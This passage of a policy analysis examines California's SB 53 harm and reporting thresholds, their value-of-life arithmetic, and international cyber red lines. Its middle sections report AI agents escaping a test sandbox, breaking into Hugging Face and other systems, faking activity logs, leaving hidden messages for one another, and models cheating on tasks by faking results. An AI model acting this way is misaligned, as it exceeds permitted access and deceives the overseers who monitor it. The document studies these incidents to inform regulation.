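It is better to ask whether the death toll is more likely than not above 50. SB 53 refers to the death of "more than 50 people" and does not require their names. The threshold is meant to measure the size of a disaster, not to decide which families receive compensation. A developer could fairly object that an average from 74 past attacks proves little about this one, since some attacks barely disrupt a hospital, and that the study's margin of error, applied to 10,000 patients, runs from about 40 deaths to more than 200. The state would need death rates from the affected hospitals, and an attack on this scale should produce enough data to estimate them.

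Collecting those data would probably take more than the 15 days allowed for reporting. In the first weeks, the Office of Emergency Services would probably hear only about victims whom hospitals had identified, and the Synnovis review suggests that hospitals would identify few. A regulator that wanted to count excess deaths would need a rule allowing a provisional estimate and a later correction.

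When a developer assesses a model before release, the only casualty figure it can use is expected excess deaths, because nobody can name the victims of an attack that hasn't happened. A company that counted only identifiable victims would miss most of the risk to hospital patients.

### Fifty-one lives and $1 billion

SB 53 treats harm to 51 people and property damage of just over $1 billion as equally catastrophic. The value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to compare the costs of safety rules with their benefits, is one way to check whether the two figures match. In an example from the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a change that prevents one death among them on average, so together they value one statistical life at $10 million. This is a value for small reductions in risk, not the amount anyone would pay to save a particular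 person.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now values a statistical life at $14.2 million, which puts 51 deaths at about $724 million. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives the health department's low, central and high values. The table applies all four values to SB 53 as signed and to the July draft.

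| Value of a statistical life | 51 deaths (as signed) | 101 deaths (July draft) | Deaths needed to exceed $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation, $14.2 million | $724 million | $1.43 billion | 71 |
| Health, low, $6.6 million | $337 million | $667 million | 152 |
| Health, central, $14.1 million | $719 million | $1.42 billion | 71 |
| Health, high, $21.5 million | $1.10 billion | $2.17 billion | 47 |

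At the usual federal values for a life, SB 53's casualty threshold is somewhat lower than its money threshold. The two thresholds imply a value of about $19.6 million for each of the 51 lives, 38 percent more than the Transportation Department's figure. The July draft implied about $9.9 million, 30 percent less than the department's figure. A threshold of 70 deaths would have matched the money threshold almost exactly. SB 1047's $500 million threshold corresponds to about 35 deaths, but it can't be compared with the bill's casualty threshold because the bill gives no number for "mass casualties".

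The two halves of SB 53's threshold are therefore roughly consistent for deaths, since the gap is much smaller than the range between the health department's own low and high values. This doesn't show that legislators did the calculation, because two round numbers could easily be this close by chance. A legislature may also reasonably think that 51 deaths are worse than a loss of $724 million. Federal agencies also disagree on how to value health. The environmental regulator announced in January 2026 that it would stop putting a dollar value on some health effects of two air pollutants, according to The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026). A month later, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its own guidance on valuing lives, partly because it differed from other agencies' approaches.

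The casualty and money thresholds do not match for injuries. The federal truck safety agency's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025) values the quality of life lost to a "serious" injury at 10.5 percent of a statistical life, and to a "critical" injury, the worst that a person can survive, at 59.3 percent. Using the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life, 51 serious injuries come to about $76 million and 51 critical ones to about $430 million, not counting medical bills and lost earnings. Under SB 53, an attack that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would be a catastrophe, but one that destroyed $900 million of property would not.

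Even for deaths, the relation between the two thresholds will change because SB 53's $1 billion is fixed. The health department expects its central value for a statistical life to rise with real incomes, and inflation will raise it further. With inflation at 3 percent a year, 51 statistical lives would be worth more than $1 billion by about 2034.

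## Why the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold

SB 53 uses its figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define which risks a large developer must assess before any attack, and to help determine whether it must report an attack to the state afterwards. The first use sets a risk threshold, which a model can cross without harming anyone, because a foreseeable and material chance of a large enough disaster is sufficient. The second sets a harm threshold, which an attack crosses only if the deaths, injuries or losses actually reach the relevant figure.

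Suppose a developer's tests suggest that its model, acting alone, could wreck a payment network and destroy $3 billion of property. That is a catastrophic risk, although nothing has happened yet. A month later, a copy of the model escapes from a test and breaks into a small software company, which spends $2 million repairing the damage. A reporting rule that counts only harm would leave out the break-in, because the damage is one five-hundredth of the $1 billion threshold. Yet the break-in may be stronger evidence about the $3 billion risk than all the tests, because the model has now attacked a real company without instructions.

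Something close to this happened in July 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for six months.

### The intrusion

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the test and meant to keep them off the internet. To get the answers to the test, the models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a public website for sharing AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or enter another company's servers.

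By 11 July the models were inside Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion with its own testing. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company made the connection on 20 July and told the public the next day. In late May, one of its teams had seen agents reach the internet without permission, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not realise how serious the activity was.

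Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions in the attack. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) took part. The known damage was small by comparison. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models. OpenAI later added that its models had copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. In an update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) also acknowledged that the models had got into four accounts on four other services.

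Nobody has reported an injury. If the clean-up had cost $10 million, the harm would have been 1 percent of SB 53's money threshold.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report only critical safety incidents, and it lists four kinds. Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied this list to the intrusion within days of OpenAI's announcement. Their Institute for Law and AI analysis, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that three of the four kinds require actual harm. New York and Illinois define critical safety incidents identically, so the result should be the same there. The table follows the definitions as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set them out in September 2025.

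| Kind of incident | Harm required | The Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to, or changing or copying of, a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury | Not covered, because nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage | Not covered, because the harm was far too small |
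| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | Not covered, because nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Open to argument |

Most people would call the intrusion a loss of control, but it doesn't legally count as one, solely because nobody was injured. If the models had broken into a factory and a machine there had crushed one worker's hand, OpenAI would have had to file a report.

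On the natural reading, the intrusion does not fall under the category for catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm above the severity threshold, so it materializes only when harm on that scale occurs. A looser reading would include the intrusion. A large developer has to assess the risk that its model will attack companies on its own, and OpenAI's models did so in July 2026. If the attack itself means that the risk materialized, any harm that followed would count, however small.

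### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company" reportable. Snow's conclusion seems correct for the three kinds of incident that require harm, but neither remark deals with deception. The office's view is also not final, because Attorney General Rob Bonta enforces SB 53, and he has announced an investigation into the intrusion.

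An event must meet every condition in the deception clause. The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". It must also do so in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure about deception. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they might simply have been using every available means to solve the task. Nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. On 26 August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an investigation which found, according to Mission Local, that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log is a clear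 way of deceiving the people who monitor a model. The clause refers to techniques, which suggests that conduct is enough, even if a developer argues that a model has no intentions and so cannot deceive.

Snow gave the state's view 16 days before that investigation appeared. That view was reasonable given the public evidence at the time, but the faked logs have weakened it.

The exception for evaluations is a poor defence. KQED reads SB 53 as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. The wording supports them, because "this behavior" refers to deception, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not to induce the models to deceive the company. Some of the unauthorized activity also began in May during training, which is not an evaluation.

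Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet, as Arnold and Llerena acknowledge. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk of disaster somewhat, so a court would want more than proof that the models were good at hacking. An intrusion that caused little financial loss and hurt nobody is far less severe than one that kills more than 50 people or destroys $1 billion of property.

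OpenAI's own descriptions support the opposite conclusion. The company called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" in July and a "warning shot" in August, and said it was evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". A larger disaster is also fairly easy to imagine, because Hugging Face hosts models that other companies download. If the agents had altered popular models, the damage could have spread to many of those companies at once.

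The word "increased" is also hard to apply, because the clause does not say what the risk should be compared with. The models were presumably just as capable the day before the attack, so the attack arguably revealed a risk without increasing it. Since the clause requires only that the event "demonstrates" the increase, it seems more sensible to compare the risk with what the developer previously believed. Oddly, a developer that had already rated its model as extremely dangerous would then have less to report than a complacent rival, because it could say that it had learned nothing new from the attack.

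The evidence available since August supports a reasonable argument that OpenAI had to report the intrusion, but that argument would probably fail. In December, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, still described the question as unclear.

### What a report would have added

The state would have learned little from a report. The form for critical safety incidents has four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July contained more information than the form requires. Arnold and Llerena list questions that neither the form nor the statement would have covered, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, and how long it took to notice.

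The outside investigation answered some of these questions, but according to Mission Local, OpenAI limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. A regulator with legal powers to investigate would not have had to accept those limits.

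Under SB 53, the state might also learn of the intrusion from the summaries of internal risks that OpenAI must send to the Office of Emergency Services. That duty depends on a risk threshold, so the small amount of harm doesn't rule it out. Large developers' frameworks must cover models that get around oversight, so OpenAI's next summary should have dealt with the intrusion in some form. But a quarterly summary may arrive long after the event, and the office must restrict access to staff with a specific need to see it. Arnold and Llerena criticise rules of this kind because the information may never reach the officials who could act on it, including those in the federal government.

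Hugging Face could also have reported the intrusion to the state. SB 53 requires the office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public, but the same definition applies and the office does not have to review them. When Hugging Face first announced the intrusion, it could not have said whose models were responsible.

### The same facts under SB 1047

Under the California Legislature's final text, SB 1047's duty to report to the attorney general applied to any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm in one of four ways. Two of them fit the Hugging Face case well: a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The definition did not require the model to deceive anyone, and it had no exception for evaluations.

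Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion because there were several ways to trigger it. He is probably right, because the chance of a serious attack was higher while hundreds of agents were loose on the internet with stolen credentials than when they were confined to a test. OpenAI could still have objected that agents looking for test answers were not on course to cause mass casualties or $500 million of damage, and the word "demonstrably" in the bill would have given that objection some force.

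The risk tests in SB 53 and SB 1047 are more similar than their different results suggest. SB 53's deception clause requires an event that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is SB 1047's test with a higher harm figure and the word "materially" added. The larger difference is that SB 53 applies this test only when a model has deceived its developer. A legislature could recover much of SB 1047's coverage by removing that condition, without changing the $1 billion figure.

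A legal duty to report the intrusion would have achieved little by itself in July. OpenAI identified the connection to Hugging Face on 20 July, so SB 1047's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, two days after the company disclosed the incident publicly. An earlier report would have been far more useful. If the unauthorized internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in late May had counted as a failure of controls, the attorney general could have known about it roughly six weeks before the attack. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that backed SB 53, claims more broadly that SB 1047 would have led to mandatory audits and to measures against this kind of loss of control. That is harder to assess because the audits would have begun only in 2026.

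### The Medicare portal

Hugging Face noticed the break-in itself and announced it within days, but other victims may not do the same. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

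The breach had only minor effects, so it would not have been reportable under any of the three kinds of incident that require harm. It came a month before the Hugging Face intrusion and involved the same company, so a prompt report might have alerted regulators to the risk, if OpenAI had noticed the breach in time. A report would not necessarily have helped Australia, because SB 53 requires a developer to tell a Californian office, not the victim or the victim's government.

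Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either.

### Why the law waits for harm

A high threshold saves developers from writing trivial reports and officials from reading them. There could be many such reports, because models often misbehave in tests. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. One model that was supposed to update a web application instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. If every such deception counted as a critical safety incident, the Office of Emergency Services would need a large staff to find the few reports that mattered. Harm is also easier to establish than risk, because a developer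 knows whether someone has been injured but can argue for months about whether a strange event made a disaster more likely.

Arnold and Llerena argue that a reporting rule based on a harm threshold gives officials little information they would not already have. If a cyberattack kills 51 people, the government will hear about it without the developer's help. They also argue that the deception clause is circular. A developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has grown, until someone has investigated, but the report is meant to start that investigation.

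In *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as an attempt to generate evidence. Legislators may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early but may be too late if they wait, so the law is supposed to supply facts for later decisions. A rule that probably misses the Hugging Face intrusion fails at that purpose. Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

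Most of the gap comes from the 2025 amendments, which limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. The only reason the Assembly's privacy committee gave for that change was the concerns of the bill's opponents. SF Public Press reported at the time that legislators had weakened a provision on reporting hacking incidents, and that critics saw loopholes in the weakened version.

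The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the July 2025 draft before it was narrowed. That version would probably have covered the Hugging Face case, because it set no minimum for financial harm from a loss of control. Hugging Face had to pay for an investigation and lost control of private data, and either might have been enough. If so, OpenAI would have had to report the intrusion even though the draft's threshold for catastrophic risk was also $1 billion.

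Wiener defended the compromise in July, telling KQED that he still considered SB 53 strong and had worked with the governor on a bill "that he would sign", though he did not regard the work as finished. His account is fair, because the veto had shown that the alternative might be no law. His later remark about SB 1047 does not contradict it, since SB 53 can be worth having and still omit something important.

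Governor Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the law's yearly review does not cover which incidents developers must report. Eight months before the intrusion, Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that under any federal version, an agency would need the power to change which incidents developers must report, because Congress can take years to amend a law.

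Arnold and Llerena also want an agency to have that power, within narrow limits. They would base reporting on how much an event is likely to change the public's understanding of the risks. Good candidates would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. Because the current reports are so short, they think the law could cover many more events, and they would keep the narrow categories for more burdensome disclosures. Companies could combine lesser incidents in periodic reports and, in an emergency, send a brief notice first and the details later.

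This seems the right approach, although "unexpected" would be hard to enforce because a developer could avoid reporting an event by claiming to have expected it. Specific events, such as a model entering another organisation's computers without permission, would be easier to check.

Any reporting duty also depends on what a developer notices. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI's alert came eight days after its models had got into Hugging Face's systems. A company with weaker monitoring might never have found out. If the law punishes late reports but does not require monitoring, it gives companies a reason not to monitor closely.

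### OpenAI's proposal

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, before release. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and put that party's private data at risk. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

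This definition has no money or casualty threshold, and the word "could" means that it can apply before a break-in happens. It would easily cover the Hugging Face intrusion, in which the models bypassed the company's security and obtained private data. It would probably cover the Medicare breach too, if the agent was able to see confidential records.

But the definition fits those cases too closely. It requires a threat to both confidential information and security controls, so it might not cover a model that shut down a hospital's computers without reading any files, which would be much more dangerous than stealing test answers. It also would not cover a model that took over its own developer's network, because the developer is not a third party. In the same month, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. A better clause would cover unauthorized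 access to or disruption of any computer system, including the developer's own.

Most of the published objections were about OpenAI's motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, as saying that the new requirements could form a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. OpenAI itself had told Newsom in 2025 that early-stage companies often could not absorb such costs. Kimura accepted that the protections might still be necessary.

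SB 53's reporting duty covers only frontier developers, not ordinary start-ups, which weakens the objection about monitoring costs. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to monitor it. The costs could still matter for the smallest frontier developers, or if legislators later extended the rules to smaller models.

Others pointed out that OpenAI had fought SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. The Next Web reports that Calvin found the company's praise for the law "a little funny" for that reason, but welcomed its request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before its release was still new to many policymakers. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting "commonsense guardrails". A Business Insider journalist noted that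 the proposal let OpenAI advertise how capable its unreleased models were and take credit for restraining them. These are reasons to distrust the company, but they do not show that the proposed rule is bad. Hugging Face's chief executive, who had no such record, had called on 3 August for compulsory disclosure of hacks by AI agents.

### What became of it

The proposal came in the last days of California's legislative session and evidently did not become law, since Bauer-Kahan was still trying to fix the reporting threshold in December. Newsom instead ordered state agencies on 18 September to draft new safety rules, and revived the idea of a "kill switch", part of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing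 and a power for the state to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

On 7 December Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, which would rewrite SB 53. Her summary, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), says the bill expands the definition of critical safety incidents to include the previous summer's loss-of-control cases. Developers would have to report incidents within 24 hours instead of 15 days, and within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, not only before releasing it. The internal model in the Hugging Face case was never meant for release, so an assessment tied to release would not have covered it.

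According to *RTFB*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the new bills, AB 1 would also add recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, to the definition of catastrophic risk. It would lower the threshold at which the law covers a model from 10^26 to 10^25 operations. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its authors to fix some technical problems. Neither his overview nor Bauer-Kahan's summary mentions a change to the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

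SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on the same day, would mainly set transparency requirements and limit the computing resources that companies can use for some AI work, according to White in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Mowshowitz adds that it would require minimum spending on safety and a delay before companies use new models for AI research. The bill also addresses what counts as a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident, but its limits on computing and the pace of development could apply long before any incident. The legislature will not begin serious work on either bill until January 2027, so both texts may change.

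AB 1 comes close to separating the two thresholds. Developers could keep using $1 billion to decide which dangers to assess, while reporting much smaller events that bear on those dangers. But the bill would also let the Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a "critical safety incident", a term that triggers only a short report under SB 53. If it could also trigger an order against a company, developers would have a much stronger reason to fight for a narrow definition, as they did in 2025. Legislators could avoid this by writing a broad definition for reports and a stricter one for emergency orders.

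## How international rules and red-line proposals measure cyber harm

California, New York and Illinois can put exact figures in their laws because each has courts and an attorney general to handle disputes over what the figures mean. Governments have much weaker ways of settling disputes with one another, and they have mostly described serious cyber harm in words rather than figures. People proposing red lines for AI have mostly done the same, although one group of scientists chose money as its main measure.

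### The Beijing statement

The closest international counterpart to SB 53's cyberattack clause is one of five red lines that scientists from China and Western countries agreed on in Beijing in March 2024, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm".

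This wording covers several things that California's definitions omit or leave unclear. It includes financial losses other than losses of property, so the cars that Jaguar Land Rover could not build would count. It doesn't restrict the target or require the harm to come from a single incident, and the plural "cyberattacks" could allow the losses from many small extortions to be added together. A model can also cross the line before it has attacked anyone, because the line is about capability. SB 53's risk assessments also cover future harm, but only risks that are foreseeable and material. The Beijing line does not mention probability, so it would prohibit a model that could carry out such an attack but almost certainly never would.

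The word "autonomously" in the Beijing line resembles SB 53's autonomy condition, but it again describes an ability. Human approvals probably kept the 2025 Claude Code spying campaign outside SB 53's definition, whereas the Beijing line would test whether Claude could have carried out the campaign without them.

The word "serious" is hard to interpret. A loss of $2 million could ruin a small company but would be negligible for a national economy, and the statement does not specify whose losses matter. "Equivalent harm" presumably includes deaths and injuries, but the statement gives no rate for converting them into money. SB 53 implies a rough rate by listing 51 victims alongside $1 billion. If the bar for "serious" is low, some models have probably crossed the line already. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 could presumably have done a few million dollars of damage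 if they had deleted files instead of looking for test answers. It is much harder to judge whether they could have done $1 billion of damage.

No government has signed the statement. The Beijing Academy of AI and the Safe AI Forum, a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the meeting. Attendees included the Turing Award-winning computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao. According to FAR.AI's own account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The scientists wanted countries to make access to their markets depend on meeting common standards, and they wanted developers to have to show that their models would not cross the lines.

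In April 2026 the dialogues met in London and took a different approach to cyberattacks. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), an article from a research institute at Tsinghua University, includes the new statement in English and Chinese. The statement is mainly about people who misuse models, and it predicts that groups or individuals with very few resources will gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. It calls on governments and developers to set "frontier cyber capability thresholds" together and write them into "a legal compact". A model above a threshold would be tested before release and, if necessary, delayed, though not necessarily permanently. This is milder than a red line, and the thresholds are again based on a model's abilities rather than an amount of loss.

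The London statement mentions large numbers once, and they differ between the English and Chinese versions. In English, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" are at stake. In the official Chinese translation, the figures are hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The discrepancy has no practical effect in that sentence, but the same error in a treaty threshold would be serious.

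### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, the best-known campaign for international red lines, has no agreed wording for a cyber red line. Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The organisers were the French Center for AI Safety, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, according to the campaign's *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The call urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 but does not list them.

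The website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines gives examples, while stressing that the campaign endorses no specific red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Its cyber example is a ban on the "uncontrolled release of cyberoffensive agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure". The ban would cover at least three things:

- AI-assisted deception that lets novices steal login details on a mass scale
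- attacks on well-defended critical infrastructure that an AI system carries out alone from beginning to end
- finding and exploiting unknown software flaws faster than defenders can consistently fix them

This example resembles SB 1047 more than SB 53, because it starts with the type of target and has no money threshold. A model that could destroy $5 billion of a clothing retailer's property would not obviously fall under it. The item on stolen logins fits poorly with the rest, since most passwords have nothing to do with infrastructure. The item on software flaws compares attackers with defenders, so a model could be unacceptable one year and acceptable the next if companies patched faster. The word "uncontrolled" would probably allow a developer to give a powerful hacking model to vetted security teams.

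More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations now support the campaign. They include Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, and the advocacy groups Encode and the Midas Project. Eleven of the supporters are former heads of state or ministers, but no government has signed. When the campaign began, Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* predicted that it would do little to change concrete rules, largely because of American opposition. That has proved right so far. The campaign has held workshops in five countries and talked to diplomats from more than twenty, but by December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement it asked for.

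At one of those workshops, in London in December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records two on cyberattacks that drew notable support but not full consensus. One would ban deploying models that can hide secret messages in ordinary output. The other would strictly limit outside models' access to sensitive national or company data and infrastructure until the models had passed security audits. Both restrict conditions that could lead to an attack, so neither requires measuring the damage.

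### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI, the Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails": people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and the public should have confidence that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

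None of the four mentions cyberattacks or defines an incident, though Burnham discussed cyberattacks in the same announcement. He cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, and said its speed and nature suggested that AI tools had made it possible. He also promised a law requiring British organisations that run essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

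The Compact is a proposal by the British government, which hopes to have it agreed in 2027, during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Burnham's office said Britain's AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards before the G20's meeting in Miami. A definition of a serious incident would fit well in those standards.

*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain cannot achieve much alone and needs the United States and China on board. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that in September the whole G20, including China and Russia, backed an American framework for light regulation. The same week, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology. Agreement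 on light rules does not rule out a narrow red line, but a government that holds this suspicion will closely scrutinize any threshold that comes from an American law.

### Scale and effects

Governments already have some rules for judging cyberattacks, but they wrote most of them for human hackers. A hypothetical attack shows how much these rules differ. A foreign intelligence agency gives an AI model a goal and lets it work on its own. Over a weekend, the model scrambles the records of several large European banks. Payments stop for nine days while the banks restore their backups, and businesses lose $3 billion in trade, but no machines break and nobody is hurt.

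The oldest of the rules is in the United Nations Charter, which prohibits countries from using force against one another. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but non-binding work that international lawyers wrote after consulting governments' legal advisers, explains how the prohibition applies to hacking. Under its rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force when its "scale and effects" are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would qualify (quoted in *Use of force*, a guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn). Bombing a dam is a use of force, so hacking its gates open and flooding the valley below would be one too.

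The manual lists eight factors to help with harder cases, but gives no figure for any of them. The factors are severity, immediacy, directness, invasiveness, measurability, military character, state involvement, and whether the law usually permits that kind of conduct.

Comparing a cyber operation with a traditional military one works best when the cyber operation has physical effects. *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, gives American examples that include opening a dam and interfering with air traffic control to make aircraft crash. Australia's 2020 position, which CCDCOE reproduces, also compares cyber operations with traditional military ones. The bank attack has no obvious military equivalent. The nearest might be a naval blockade, which also severely restricts trade but involves warships.

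Many lawyers would therefore say that the bank attack is not a use of force. *Elements of Use of Force* says that an act which damages something other than a person or an object probably falls outside the prohibition. The Charter's history supports this view. CCDCOE explains that the drafters expressly refused to widen the prohibition beyond its strict meaning, even though economic pressure can threaten a country's security. But some lawyers argue that disruption should count if it is "significant enough to affect state security", and nine days without payments might well meet that test.

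Some European governments have moved towards the second view. In a 2019 letter, excerpted on the Cyber Policy Portal, the Netherlands argued that the effects of an operation decide whether the prohibition applies, "not the manner in which those effects are achieved". It also said it could not rule out that a very serious financial or economic impact might be enough. France said in the same year that an operation without physical effects could be a use of force. Norway went further in 2021 and gave an example close to the invented attack, digital sabotage of a country's banking system that causes widespread economic effects and destabilisation.

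Even these governments have not named an amount. Their caution is understandable, because a use of force grave enough to be an armed attack gives the victim a right to defend itself by force. If the threshold were a fixed sum, an estimate of financial loss could become grounds for war. Even if the bank attack did not count as a use of force, it might still break other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another country's affairs.

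The Charter's prohibition applies only to governments, so it would cover the intelligence agency but not a criminal gang or an AI model that attacked the banks with no government behind it.

### The EU's list of factors

The European Union has the most developed written test of how serious a cyberattack is. Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2019) allows it to freeze the assets of people and organisations responsible for attacks that have a "significant effect" and threaten the EU or its members from outside. The regulation lists seven factors:

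- the scope, scale, impact or severity of the disruption
- the number of people and organisations affected
- the number of member states concerned
- the amount of economic loss
- the economic benefit to the attacker
- the amount or nature of the data stolen
- the nature of any commercially sensitive data that the attacker saw

The list is open-ended, since the factors "include any of the following", and one of them may be enough. Two of the factors, the number of people affected and the attacker's gain, have no counterpart in California's definitions. Counting everyone affected includes people who lost access to their money or medical records but were not injured. The attacker's gain is often easier to establish than the victim's loss, for example when investigators can trace a ransom payment but the victim is still working out what the shutdown cost.

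The regulation also settles some points that California left to its courts. Under it, unauthorized access to a computer system is a cyberattack in itself. Interference with data includes "theft of data, funds, economic resources or intellectual property", so stealing data counts whether or not copying a file damages it. Attempts count if their potential effect is significant, so an attack stopped at the last minute can still lead to sanctions.

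The hypothetical bank attack would easily meet this test because it caused a large economic loss, disrupted banking in several countries and came from outside the EU. The result would be the same whether the $3 billion was property damage, lost revenue or lost profit, although that distinction would determine the outcome under SB 53.

California's SB 53 leaves out attacks that people direct, whereas the EU needs a person or organisation to punish. It can punish anyone who plans, assists or encourages an attack, or facilitates it "by action or omission". If a model attacked the banks with nobody directing it, the EU would have no obvious target. It might argue that a careless developer had facilitated the attack by omission, but the drafters in 2019 were surely thinking of hackers' accomplices.

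A list this loose can work because the governments of the member states apply it after the event, using whatever intelligence they have. They can weigh the diplomatic consequences, and they must agree unanimously before sanctioning anyone. A company trying to predict whether its model could cause a "significant effect" would learn very little from the seven factors, because nearly any sizeable attack involves at least one of them.

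### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

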